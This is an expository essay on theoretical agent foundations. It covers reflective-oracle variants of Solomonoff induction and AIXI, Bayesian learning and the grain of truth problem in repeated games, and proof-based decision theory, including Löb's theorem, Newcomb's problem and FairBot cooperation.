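*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces the ordinary programs in Solomonoff's and Hutter's definitions with machines that consult a reflective oracle. The resulting class of hypotheses contains every estimable probability distribution, as well as a predictor that dominates every hypothesis in the class, including itself.

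Wyeth and colleagues construct one such predictor, Q. As with M, predicting the next bit from the mixture requires dividing the longer string's probability by the shorter one's, both of which can only be approximated from below. Q instead divides the mixture's probability for the longer string by its own probability for the shorter one, which it estimates by querying the oracle about itself. Since the oracle distributes any probability that Q loses by running forever, the result is a proper probability distribution, and it gives every string at least as much probability as the mixture does.

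This changes what happens to the opponent that always contradicts M. Suppose an opponent uses the reflective oracle to check whether Q's probability that the next bit is 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. This opponent is now one of Q's hypotheses. If it has weight 2⁻²⁰, dominance implies that the expected sum of the squared differences between Q's probabilities and the true ones is at most 10 · ln 2, about 6.9. Whenever Q's probability is not exactly 1/2, the opponent is certain to output the bit that Q rates less likely, so the squared difference is more than 1/4. The expected number of such rounds is therefore below 28. In all other rounds, Q's probability is exactly 1/2 and the opponent's bit is random. In the long run, a player who guesses using Q is right about half the time, whereas M's guesses are all wrong against its own opponent. An opponent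 with a stronger oracle, which could detect when Q's probability is exactly 1/2, could still defeat Q every time.

Reflective AIXI is also easier to approximate than AIXI. The exactly optimal AIXI is not limit-computable for some universal priors, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI has a randomised anytime algorithm, because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. They call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedding an agent in its world.

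The class of environments an agent reasons about can include the agent without being universal. For example, an agent that uses one of the weaker reflective oracles still gives probability zero to the possibility that the visitors' box will answer every halting question correctly forever.

### Predicting one's own actions

A simpler way to embed AIXI would be to let M predict the agent's actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this joint AIXI and test it in an environment where the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. AIXI's ordinary mixture includes this environment, so it gives the observed rewards at least a fixed positive probability, whatever the agent does. But for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI gives the rewards a probability that falls towards zero, even though each reward just copies the action before it.

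Such sequences are not computable, and the proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would produce such sequences itself. If joint AIXI learned to output 1 every time, the whole history would be computable and M would predict it well. They also show that M, once normalised, learns every deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

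Kusum shows that the reflective predictor can learn random patterns of this kind too. Suppose each even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. We can build a comparison predictor that predicts each even-numbered bit with certainty and copies the main predictor's forecasts for the odd-numbered bits. If it copies M, it need not be one of M's hypotheses, because M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable. But a machine with the oracle can compute the reflective predictor's forecasts, so a comparison predictor that copies those is one of the reflective predictor's hypotheses. If that hypothesis has weight 2⁻²⁰, the reflective predictor's total log loss on the even-numbered bits is at most 20 bits, however the odd-numbered bits are chosen.

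The same method works for a rule that only limits the probability of a 1 at certain positions to a range, such as 0.6 to 0.8. If the comparison predictor again has weight 2⁻²⁰, the reflective predictor's forecast misses the permitted range by more than 0.1 at most 693 times in expectation over the infinite sequence. It is still unknown whether ordinary normalised M learns random rules that apply only at some positions.

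In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own future actions as well as its environment. It chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones. Their convergence results assume that the agent's strategy is among those it considers possible. Wyeth and colleagues prove that this assumption holds if the agent's beliefs cover all strategies computable with a reflective oracle.

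*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself, so an agent's own action can be evidence about what similar agents will do. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a universal prior favours it. The article uses reflective oracles to put the agents inside their own hypothesis class, and compares these oracles with the reflective universal inductor, which it introduces for the same purpose.

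These agents can choose differently from those of Fallenstein and colleagues, even with the same oracle. One example is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, played once against a copy. An agent that considers only what its action causes will defect, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does. An agent that treats its action as evidence, and believes the copy will match it with probability c, expects 3c from cooperating and 4 − 3c from defecting, so it cooperates if c is above 2/3. A reflective oracle makes the mutual predictions consistent, but it doesn't determine which of these ways of evaluating actions is rational.

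*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists two shortcomings of AIXI: it cannot regard itself as part of its environment, and it cannot consider other AIXI agents there. It credits Meulemans and colleagues with addressing both. The reflective variants of 2015 had already addressed the second, so Meulemans and colleagues mainly add the agent's beliefs about itself.

### Which oracle, and who shares it?

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. Both get 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they collide. The game has three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each picks a side at random. For each equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes the drivers play it, so the choice of oracle determines the equilibrium. The theory explains how the drivers' expectations can be consistent, but not why they keep left in one country and right in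 another. Wyeth and colleagues' search doesn't remove this arbitrariness, because the oracle it finds can depend on the order in which it tries proposals.

The drivers must also share the oracle. If both drivers keep left under one driver's oracle and both keep right under the other's, each acts on consistent beliefs and they collide. In a repeated game they could learn from the collisions, because "always keep right" is a computable strategy. But an agent with a different oracle may follow a strategy outside the first agent's hypotheses, which the first agent is not guaranteed to learn.

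Wyeth and colleagues admit that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify. They find it more sensible for a single agent to use one oracle to predict both itself and its environment, which works even if the true environment uses no oracle. They also suggest, more speculatively, that members of a common culture or the parts of one mind might share something like a reflective oracle. This seems reasonable for conventions such as which side of the road to drive on, but much less so for strangers or opponents who have had no chance to coordinate.

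Agents with reflective oracles also have unlimited computing power and, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, are assumed to know all the consequences of their own beliefs. The limit-computable search doesn't make these agents practical to run, because its answers may take arbitrarily long to settle. Even for simple games, the oracle's answers amount to a Nash equilibrium, which is probably hard to find quickly. Wyeth and Hutter consider this the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and they leave open how such an agent would treat opportunities to improve itself. Faster hardware or a more efficient program would not improve its choices, so the theory can't yet explain when a real agent should seek either.

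## Can agents that model each other learn to predict each other?

A shared reflective oracle can make players' beliefs about each other consistent, but players who don't know each other's strategies still have to learn them from the moves they see. This is harder than learning about a passive environment, because the players change their behaviour as they learn. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which such learning succeeds.

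In their setting, the players repeat a game forever and see all past moves. Each player knows his own payoffs, discounts later rounds, updates his beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to those beliefs. If his beliefs give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies, his forecasts of future play become accurate. Once every player's forecasts are accurate, each player's strategy is almost a best response to what the others actually do, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

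The simplest way to meet the condition is to have a grain of truth, which means giving positive weight to the strategies the other players actually use. Dominance then limits how many times, on average, a player's forecasts can be far off, however long the game lasts.

The condition guarantees learning, but players can sometimes learn without it. *Fixed points in mortal population games* therefore claims too much when it states that learning fails if the condition isn't met. Suppose the opponent flips a fair coin in every round, and the player believes that the coin has a fixed bias, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The player is certain that the long-run share of heads won't be exactly 1/2, so his beliefs violate the condition. But after h heads in n rounds, he forecasts another head with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches the true probability of 1/2.

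A player's beliefs must give positive probability to the strategies that rational opponents choose, which are best responses to the opponents' own beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that same class. A class with one strategy for each player meets this condition if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but then the players have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is too large, because a belief can give positive probability to only countably many strategies.

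### A class that works for the prisoner's dilemma

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let gₜ be the strategy that cooperates until t rounds have passed or the other player has defected, and then defects forever. The class contains gₜ for every t, along with g∞, which never defects first.

The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 if only one player defects. Let each round count 0.9 times as much as the one before. Suppose a player believes that his opponent is g∞ with probability q and g₁₀ otherwise, and both have cooperated for nine rounds. If he defects in round 10, he gets 4 and then 1 forever, for a discounted total of 13. If he cooperates for as long as his opponent does, his total is 30 against g∞ but only 11.1 against g₁₀, which defects in round 11. He should therefore keep cooperating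 if q is above about 0.1 and otherwise defect in round 10, as g₉ does.

In general, once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to defect forever too. Until then, the player only has to choose whether and when to defect. His best response is therefore always in the class, and two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

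Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the example fails if tit-for-tat is added to the class. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose a player gives it probability 0.2 and g₁₀ probability 0.8. His best response is to defect in round 10, just before g₁₀ would, and then to cooperate in round 11 so that the opponent will cooperate again if he is playing tit-for-tat. Neither tit-for-tat nor any gₜ does this, so his best response lies outside the class. Adding it would change what players can believe, which might create new best responses that are also outside the class.

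### Why richer classes fail

The diagonal argument against computable predictors also shows that the class of all computable strategies, though a natural choice, doesn't contain its own best responses. Suppose someone playing matching pennies cares only about the current round and gives every computable strategy positive weight. If a program could compute his best response, another program could use it to make him lose every round. But he would learn to predict that program and start to win, which is a contradiction.

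A similar argument works without any mention of programs. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, if players' beliefs are diverse enough in a certain sense, each player chooses a strategy that his opponent was certain he would not play. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), which appeared in a journal in 2005, generalises the result. As Wyeth and colleagues restate it, no class of strategies can have all of these properties:

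- Learnability: each player learns to predict any strategy in the class that his opponent may use.
- Caution and symmetry: the class also contains simple variants of its strategies, such as those that swap heads and tails.
- Purity: for each randomised strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomised one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: the class contains a nearly best response to each player's beliefs.

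Matching pennies shows why. By consistency and purity, the class contains a deterministic strategy b that is nearly a best response for the player who wants to match. By symmetry, it also contains the strategy that always chooses the opposite of b. By learnability, the player who wants to match would learn to predict this opponent and could then win almost every round. But b loses every round against this opponent, so b is not nearly a best response after all.

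The result doesn't apply to games in which one action is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does. It therefore doesn't apply to Kalai and Lehrer's example, since defection is such an action in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only the strategies an optimising opponent would use, not every strategy in the class. He shows that this weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games. This is plausible for two drivers who want to keep to the same side. A strategy that always chooses the side the other driver avoids would make any forecast wrong, but no driver who wants to avoid a collision would use it. In matching pennies, one player does want to use such a strategy, so the reply is weaker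 there.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found a different obstacle. Suppose we add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff in matching pennies, and tell each player only his own payoffs. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected payoffs, which happens with probability zero. So he almost always picks one side without randomising. If his opponent could predict his choice, she would exploit it, and if he could predict her response, he would choose differently. Foster and Young conclude that in these games the players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to equilibrium.

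### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues fix one reflective oracle and consider all strategies that a program can carry out by flipping coins and querying the oracle. This class contains every computable strategy. It also contains best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the class the other players use, because players can use the oracle to choose between actions.

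Wyeth and colleagues add a strategy ζ that belongs to the class and dominates every strategy in it. They build ζ the same way as the predictor Q. A player who uses ζ as his belief about each opponent has a grain of truth about every opponent who plays a strategy from the class. His own best response is also in the class, so his opponents can have a grain of truth about him. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that Bayesian players of a computable repeated game come to play as in a Nash equilibrium, to within any chosen ε.

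In matching pennies, this means that two players who care little about the future end up choosing heads about half the time. Their randomising is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. To see why it happens, suppose each player cares only about the current round and gives weight 2⁻²⁰ to the other's strategy. If one player's forecast is not exactly 1/2, he makes a definite choice. If his opponent's forecast of that choice is off by less than 1/2, she makes the definite choice that beats it. His own forecast must then be off by at least 1/2, since otherwise he would have chosen differently. By dominance, each player's forecast can be this wrong in at most 28 rounds on average. So both forecasts are exactly 1/2, and the players leave their choices to the oracle, in all but at most 56 rounds on average.

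Leike and colleagues had already stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to their solution. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three people who wrote the earlier article, point out that the article gave no proof for known repeated games and did not construct the required class of strategies. It also said that players must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. The later article supplies the missing proof and extends reflective oracles from binary choices to any finite set of actions and percepts. Wyeth has since posted a small erratum that deletes a mistaken mention of oracle access from a proof about ordinary programs that flip coins, and this does not affect the theorems about games.

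### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players are playing matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first player wins two-thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always playing heads. The second could win more than a third by playing tails more often. But each player's prior gives a very high probability to his never receiving a reward again if he changes his behaviour. Each prior also gives the true environment positive weight, and each player correctly predicts what happens while he keeps to his current behaviour. Neither ever tries anything else, so neither learns that he could change without losing all future reward.

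Someone who knew the payoffs could not hold such a belief. In an unknown game, players need a reason to experiment, and Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, gives them one. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. Each period lasts until the rewards after it make up only a small share of the total expected when the period began. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a share of 1%, this takes 44 steps. The share shrinks towards zero over time, so the periods grow longer.

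If the second player in the example used Thompson sampling, he would sometimes act as if he were in the true environment and play tails. A single reward after playing tails would refute the belief that any change brings permanent ruin. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent uses Thompson sampling over all environments computable with their shared oracle, the probability that each agent's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. This holds for every ε > 0 and every computable game, and the agents don't need to know that there are other players. The strategies are limit-computable if the oracle is.

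In the earlier article, Leike and colleagues wrote that it doesn't matter for the theorem if the prior's weights add up to less than 1, as those of the universal prior do. Wyeth and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling may then fail to pick an environment. They require weights that add up to 1 and that a program can estimate to any precision, with the oracle's help if necessary.

The equilibrium that Thompson samplers approach is also weaker than it sounds. The agents learn only about situations that arise, so they may still respond badly to moves that nobody makes. They also risk real losses as they learn. Suppose a game contains a button that ends an agent's rewards forever, and the agent at first thinks that pressing it might increase its rewards. It may well press the button to find out. After that, every strategy earns nothing, so anything the agent does counts as a best response.

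### How the solution avoids the impossibility results

No class can have all four of Nachbar's properties, and the class built from a reflective oracle lacks purity. To show this, Wyeth and colleagues number all programs that can consult the oracle. They define a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle on whether program t is more likely to play 1 than 0, then plays the opposite of the answer. If program t is deterministic, the strategy is certain to play a different action in that round. So every deterministic strategy in the class eventually takes an action to which this randomised strategy gives probability zero. The proof that the four properties conflict requires a deterministic near-best response, which the class need not contain.

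Wyeth and colleagues answer Foster and Young in part by excluding the games that Foster and Young describe. Their class covers only payoffs that a program can estimate with the oracle's help, and a randomly chosen real number almost never meets this condition. They add that the oracle can make the expected payoffs of heads and tails exactly equal, because its answers determine how the probability that a program never finishes is divided.

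This escape is narrower than the one from Nachbar's result because it limits the games rather than the strategies, but it covers random payoffs with any finite number of digits. Each additional random binary digit in a player's payoffs adds about one bit to the description of her strategy, which roughly halves the strategy's weight in a universal prior. This raises the bound on the number of rounds in which her opponent's forecast is off by more than 0.1 by about 35. The bound becomes infinite if the payoffs have endless random digits, which is consistent with Foster and Young's result. Their obstacle disappears when payoffs are in whole cents and the players share a reflective oracle.

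### Agents that predict their own choices

An agent that plans ahead usually assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI instead predicts its later actions, as people often do when they doubt that they will stick to a plan. This could avoid a search through possible plans that takes a lot of computation.

Its choices then depend on how well it expects to act. In the earlier example with two levers, lever A always gives 0.6, while lever B gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, with equal probability. AIXI pulls B first because it will switch to A if B gives nothing. Suppose instead that an agent expects to choose its second lever at random. Its expected total reward is 1.15 if it pulls A first and only 1.05 if it pulls B first, since it doesn't expect to use what it learns. If it expects to choose the better lever 90% of the time, the totals are 1.19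 for A first and 1.25 for B first, so it tries B first.

Self-AIXI's own strategy must be among those it considers possible. This is the grain of truth problem with one player, so the class built from a reflective oracle meets the requirement. Wyeth and colleagues also note that Catt and colleagues' formula for the value of an action ignores that action when predicting later ones, which was probably unintended. They don't complete the proof that self-predicting agents come to behave like AIXI. That proof also requires the agent to behave reasonably in situations its own strategy would avoid, and nobody has shown this for any class of strategies and environments.

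### Agents with limited time

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, observed that the problem returns when agents have limited resources. Suppose an agent considers every opponent whose program takes at most one second per move. It has to run many of these programs to compare their predictions, so it needs more than a second per move itself. An identical opponent is therefore too slow to be among its hypotheses. Giving both agents more time doesn't help, because each would use the extra time to consider slower opponents.

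Kosoy thinks reflective oracles prove that the problem can be solved in principle, but doubts that they will lead to a practical solution. A bounded agent would have to replace the oracle with an approximation, and different agents may well use different ones. She also thinks that good play against other agents should come from a general ability to deal with things more complex than oneself, but finds it unclear how a reflective oracle would help in realistic environments without other agents.

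Kosoy's alternative is to let hypotheses be incomplete. An agent that can't simulate its opponent may still notice some regularity, such as that every second move repeats the one before. Kosoy represents such a hypothesis as the set of all probability distributions that fit the regularity. She describes these sets with programs that rely on an unknown source to answer some questions, and the agent assumes nothing about that source. A computable hypothesis of this kind can be true of an uncomputable opponent.

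The agent can't maximise expected utility over a set of distributions. Kosoy proposes that it should minimise its greatest possible regret, a rule due to the statistician Leonard Savage, and calls such agents Bayes-Savage agents. Suppose a player wins by matching his opponent's choice of heads or tails, and knows only that she plays heads with some probability between 0.3 and 0.9. If he plays heads with probability x, his regret is at most 0.8(1 − x) when she favours heads and at most 0.4x when she favours tails. His greatest possible regret is smallest at x = 2/3, where both bounds are about 0.27. If he instead maximised the payoff he could guarantee, he would choose x = 1/2 and ignore the fact that heads is the better bet over most of the range.

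This rule can require randomisation without an oracle, and if the player knew nothing about his opponent, he would play heads half the time. But the plan that minimises regret at the start may stop doing so after new observations, so Kosoy has the agent choose its whole strategy in advance and stick to it. She hoped that incomplete hypotheses would lead to convergence theorems for several agents, but her proposal is a research programme and doesn't prove any.

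Limit-computable strategies are also far from usable, because the search for the oracle's answers may take arbitrarily long to settle. If both players stopped the search after a fixed time, the convergence theorems would no longer apply. An opponent with more computing time could also calculate a stopped player's probabilities in advance and, in matching pennies, win more than half the rounds on average whenever those probabilities differed from 1/2.

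For some games, much simpler methods reach a weaker kind of equilibrium. Suppose both players of matching pennies use exponential weights with two strategies, always heads and always tails. Over 10,000 rounds, each has an expected regret of at most 59 wins, so neither could gain more than about 0.012 wins per round, on average, by switching to a constant choice against the other's average behaviour. Each player needs only a running score for each side of the coin, but neither learns to predict the other's next move.

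## What does decision theory gain by giving the agent a halting oracle?

An agent that can predict everyone else still has to compare its possible actions, including those it won't take. If the agent is a deterministic program that knows its own code, it is unclear what "if I acted differently" means. A halting oracle offers one way to make this precise. The agent uses it only to find out which statements have proofs, not to predict anything.

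The question is important in updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses its algorithm's output and counts the consequences of that output wherever someone runs or predicts the algorithm. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box 1 holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in box 2 if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take box 2 alone or both boxes. The contents are already fixed, so taking both always adds $1,000. But if the predictor works by running the agent's program, an agent that takes both finds box 2 empty. UDT therefore recommends taking box 2 alone.

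A program could apply UDT by proving statements of the form "if I take action a, I get utility u" and picking the action with the largest u. But in logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So an agent that can prove it won't take an action can also prove that the action would yield any utility, high or low.

### A proof that makes itself true

Such proofs can mislead an agent because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. By Löb's theorem, if S proves "if P has a proof in S, then P", then S also proves P. To see why, suppose S proves the conditional, and add "not P" to S as an axiom. The larger theory proves that S has no proof of P. This means that adding "not P" to S causes no contradiction, so the larger theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem,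 only an inconsistent theory can do that, so "not P" contradicts S, and S proves P.

Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. Let X be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 note, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 note, it gets nothing". The agent first looks for a proof of X and takes the $5 note if it finds one.

If X has a proof, the agent takes the $5 note. Both halves of X are then true, the second because the agent doesn't take the $10 note. This argument can be carried out in S, so S proves that if X has a proof, X is true. By Löb's theorem, S proves X. The agent therefore finds a proof of X and takes the $5 note. The proof is valid, but X is true only because the agent acts on the proof.

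*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* gives a similar case in which a separate program supplies the proofs. Checking that each proof is valid doesn't protect the agent. A designer could also create the problem by accident. If finding the second option's value takes a long computation, a proof that isn't misleading has to include that computation, but the misleading proof can leave it out. An agent that tries short proofs first may then find the misleading one first.

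*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) derives the same failure for an agent that looks for a separate statement about each action. The derivation works only if S can prove enough about the order of the agent's search. Otherwise a similar argument would prove that the agent takes the $10 note, contradicting the first conclusion.

### The 2011 model

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes a solution that he developed with Vladimir Nesov. (Vladimir Slepnev is the LessWrong user cousin_it.) The world is a program U that returns a utility, and the agent is a program A that U runs as a subroutine. Both may call a halting oracle, and A has the source code of both. A follows three steps:

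1. If S proves that A does not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. For each action a, find a number u such that S proves "if A takes a, then U returns u". If some action has no such number, give up.
3. Take the action with the largest u.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". The agent uses the oracle only to check whether a program that searches for a proof of a given statement in S ever halts. The search program doesn't call the oracle, so an ordinary halting oracle is enough, even if the statement is about A or U, and the agent doesn't need the random answers of a reflective oracle.

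In Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking box 2 alone and action 2 be taking both boxes. U runs A twice, first to determine the contents of box 2 and then to determine which boxes A takes. By Slepnev's first lemma, S proves that U returns 1,000,000 if A takes action 1 and 1,000 if A takes action 2. S can prove this from the code of U without examining the code of A.

The second lemma is that S proves no other values. Suppose S also proved that U returns 42 if A takes action 1. Together with the first lemma, this would let S prove that A does not take action 1. In step 1, A would then take an action that S had proved it would not take, so S would have proved something false, which is impossible if S is sound. So the agent finds only the values 1,000,000 and 1,000, and it takes box 2 alone.

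If S is sound, the agent never acts on step 1, but step 1 still prevents misleading proofs. In the example with two notes, S proves that taking the $10 note brings $10. If S also proved X, it would prove that the agent leaves the $10 note, and the agent would then take it because of step 1, so a sound S cannot prove X.

S cannot prove which action A takes. If S proved that A takes action 1, it would also prove that A doesn't take action 2, and A would then take action 2. We can prove that A takes action 1 because we assume that S is sound, which S cannot prove about itself. S's inability to prove A's action depends on the oracle. If A were an ordinary program that halted, S could prove its output by following the run step by step. No such program could carry out step 1 for proofs of every length.

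The theory must also be sound, because a consistent theory can still mislead the agent. A calculation in the comments on Slepnev's post implies that this happens with the theory that adds to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory is consistent if PA is, but it proves that every statement is provable in it, including the statement that A does not take action 1. If A checks action 1 first, the theory therefore proves that step 1 makes A take action 1, and hence that A does not take action 2. In reality, A finds no proof about action 1, moves on to action 2, finds the proof that it does not take action 2, and so takes both boxes for $1,000.

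Benson-Tilsen shows that agents of this kind can't easily do without the first step. He considers agents that skip it and ask the oracle about the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order, stopping at the first payoff with a proof. To be sure of the best result whatever the payoffs are, the agent must begin with the highest possible payoff for every action. This has the same effect as the first step, because if S proved that the agent would not take an action, the agent would credit that action with the highest payoff and would have a reason to take it.

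Benson-Tilsen nevertheless finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He is also unsure whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule.

### Calculating what an uncomputable agent does

No ordinary program can run A in general, but a program can often work out what A does by using provability logic, in which □P means "PA proves P". The axioms include Löb's theorem and the principle that if PA proves P and "if P, then Q", it proves Q. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that this logic contains exactly the general principles about provability that PA can prove. A program can decide whether any formula follows from the axioms.

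*From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate agents into this logic. Suppose U returns 10 if A takes action 1 and 5 otherwise. A takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so brings 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Let a mean "A takes action 1" and u mean "U returns 10". The two programs then give

u ↔ a,  a ↔ □(a → u).

Replacing u with a in the second formula gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so a is true and the agent gets 10. Newcomb's problem has the same formulas, with 1,000,000 in place of 10 and 1,000 in place of 5.

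This agent has no separate rule against provable inaction, so PA can prove that it takes action 1. *Third-person counterfactuals* notes that an agent without the rule may lack a definite forecast for an action it doesn't take. Omitting the rule does no harm here, because the agent looks for the best payoff first.

In more complicated problems, a may remain on both sides of the formula. If every a on the right is inside a □, the fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees a solution that doesn't mention a, and all solutions are provably equivalent. The universe can run the agent, but the agent can't run the universe that contains it and has to reason about it through proofs, so the agent's formula meets this condition.

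A program can check whether the solution is true by evaluating it at successive levels. At level 0, □P is true for every P, as it would be if PA were inconsistent. At each higher level, □P is true if P is true at all lower levels. A formula's truth value stops changing after finitely many levels, and the final value is correct, given that PA is sound.

### Cooperation by proof

The same logic applies to two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's code. A program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. But it will then defect against a copy with even one extra comment in its code, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

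*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Slepnev found a proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other, though it may seem that each would wait for the other and both would defect. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom initially gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". By the definitions of the two programs, □B → A and □A → B. If PA proves "A and B", it proves A and it proves B, so both programs cooperate. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's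 theorem, PA proves "A and B", and both programs find the proof they need.

The argument works even if the two programs have different code or are written in different programming languages. But its conclusion depends on what the programs try to prove. If each defected when it could prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperated, the same argument would show that both defect.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so with the payoffs used earlier FairBot gets 3 when it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if two conditions hold. PA must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent must prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

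PrudentBot needs the added axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, since it would then prove its own consistency.

We can calculate each program's move with the levels described above:

| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
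| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

The last column gives the actual moves. Barasz and colleagues also prove that PrudentBot needs something like its second condition. Suppose a program considers only what PA proves about its opponent's move against it. If PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then the program also cooperates with CooperateBot.

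### Doing without the oracle

Ordinary programs can use the same ideas if they limit the length of the proofs they search. For the 2011 agent, step 1 can search all proofs of up to L characters, and step 2 only much shorter ones. If step 2 found a misleading proof about an action, we could combine it with the proof of the action's real outcome to show that the agent doesn't take that action. If L is large enough, step 1 would already have found the combined proof, and the agent would have taken the action. S can now prove what the agent does by following its run, but if S is sound, any such proof is longer than L.

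The designer of this agent has to choose the limits, and a genuine proof may be too long for step 2. Slepnev objected to an earlier version with a length limit because the code of the universe doesn't determine what the limit should be. An agent with an oracle needs no limit, and takes whichever action S proves to be best, if there is one. The oracle therefore mainly simplifies the definition of the best action. The agent doesn't need the oracle to take box 2 alone in Newcomb's problem.

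Critch also defines a bounded version of FairBot, FairBotₖ, which searches all proofs of up to about k characters and then stops. The usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because a proof might exist but be too long for FairBotₖ to find. Critch proves a bounded form for statements p(k) that depend on a number k. Suppose S proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, S proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

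How fast f must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when S has to verify it. Critch expects the length to increase only proportionally in well-designed proof systems, in which case f need only grow faster than log k. FairBotₖ meets this requirement because its search limit grows in proportion to k. The proof that two copies cooperate has a fixed part and a part that mentions k, and writing k takes only about log k characters, so the proof fits within the limit for large enough k.

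Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different limits on proof length. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other does, and must search through longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. The theorem doesn't give a figure for how large the limits must be. A blind search would be infeasible because, with 100 possible symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters.

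### Where proof-based agents fail

In the prisoner's dilemma against an identical program, S can prove that both programs make the same move. The 2011 agent therefore finds that cooperating brings 3 and defecting brings 1, and cooperates. If the programs or the payoffs differ, S may not prove any value for some action, and the agent gives up. The discussion of Slepnev's model calls the case of different programs moderately difficult and the case of different payoffs very difficult. Barasz and colleagues add that their method doesn't resolve the bargaining problem that programs like FairBot face in games with several good outcomes. If the two programs favour different divisions, proving that an opponent will agree to a fair division doesn't help.

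The agent can also do badly when the predictor has less computing power than it does. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem searches the proofs of S up to a million characters and fills box 2 only if it finds a proof that the agent takes box 2 alone. S has no proof of what the 2011 agent does, so box 2 stays empty. S can prove that the box is empty because the predictor searches only finitely many proofs. The agent therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A program that always takes box 2 alone would get $1,000,000, because S has a short proof that it does so.

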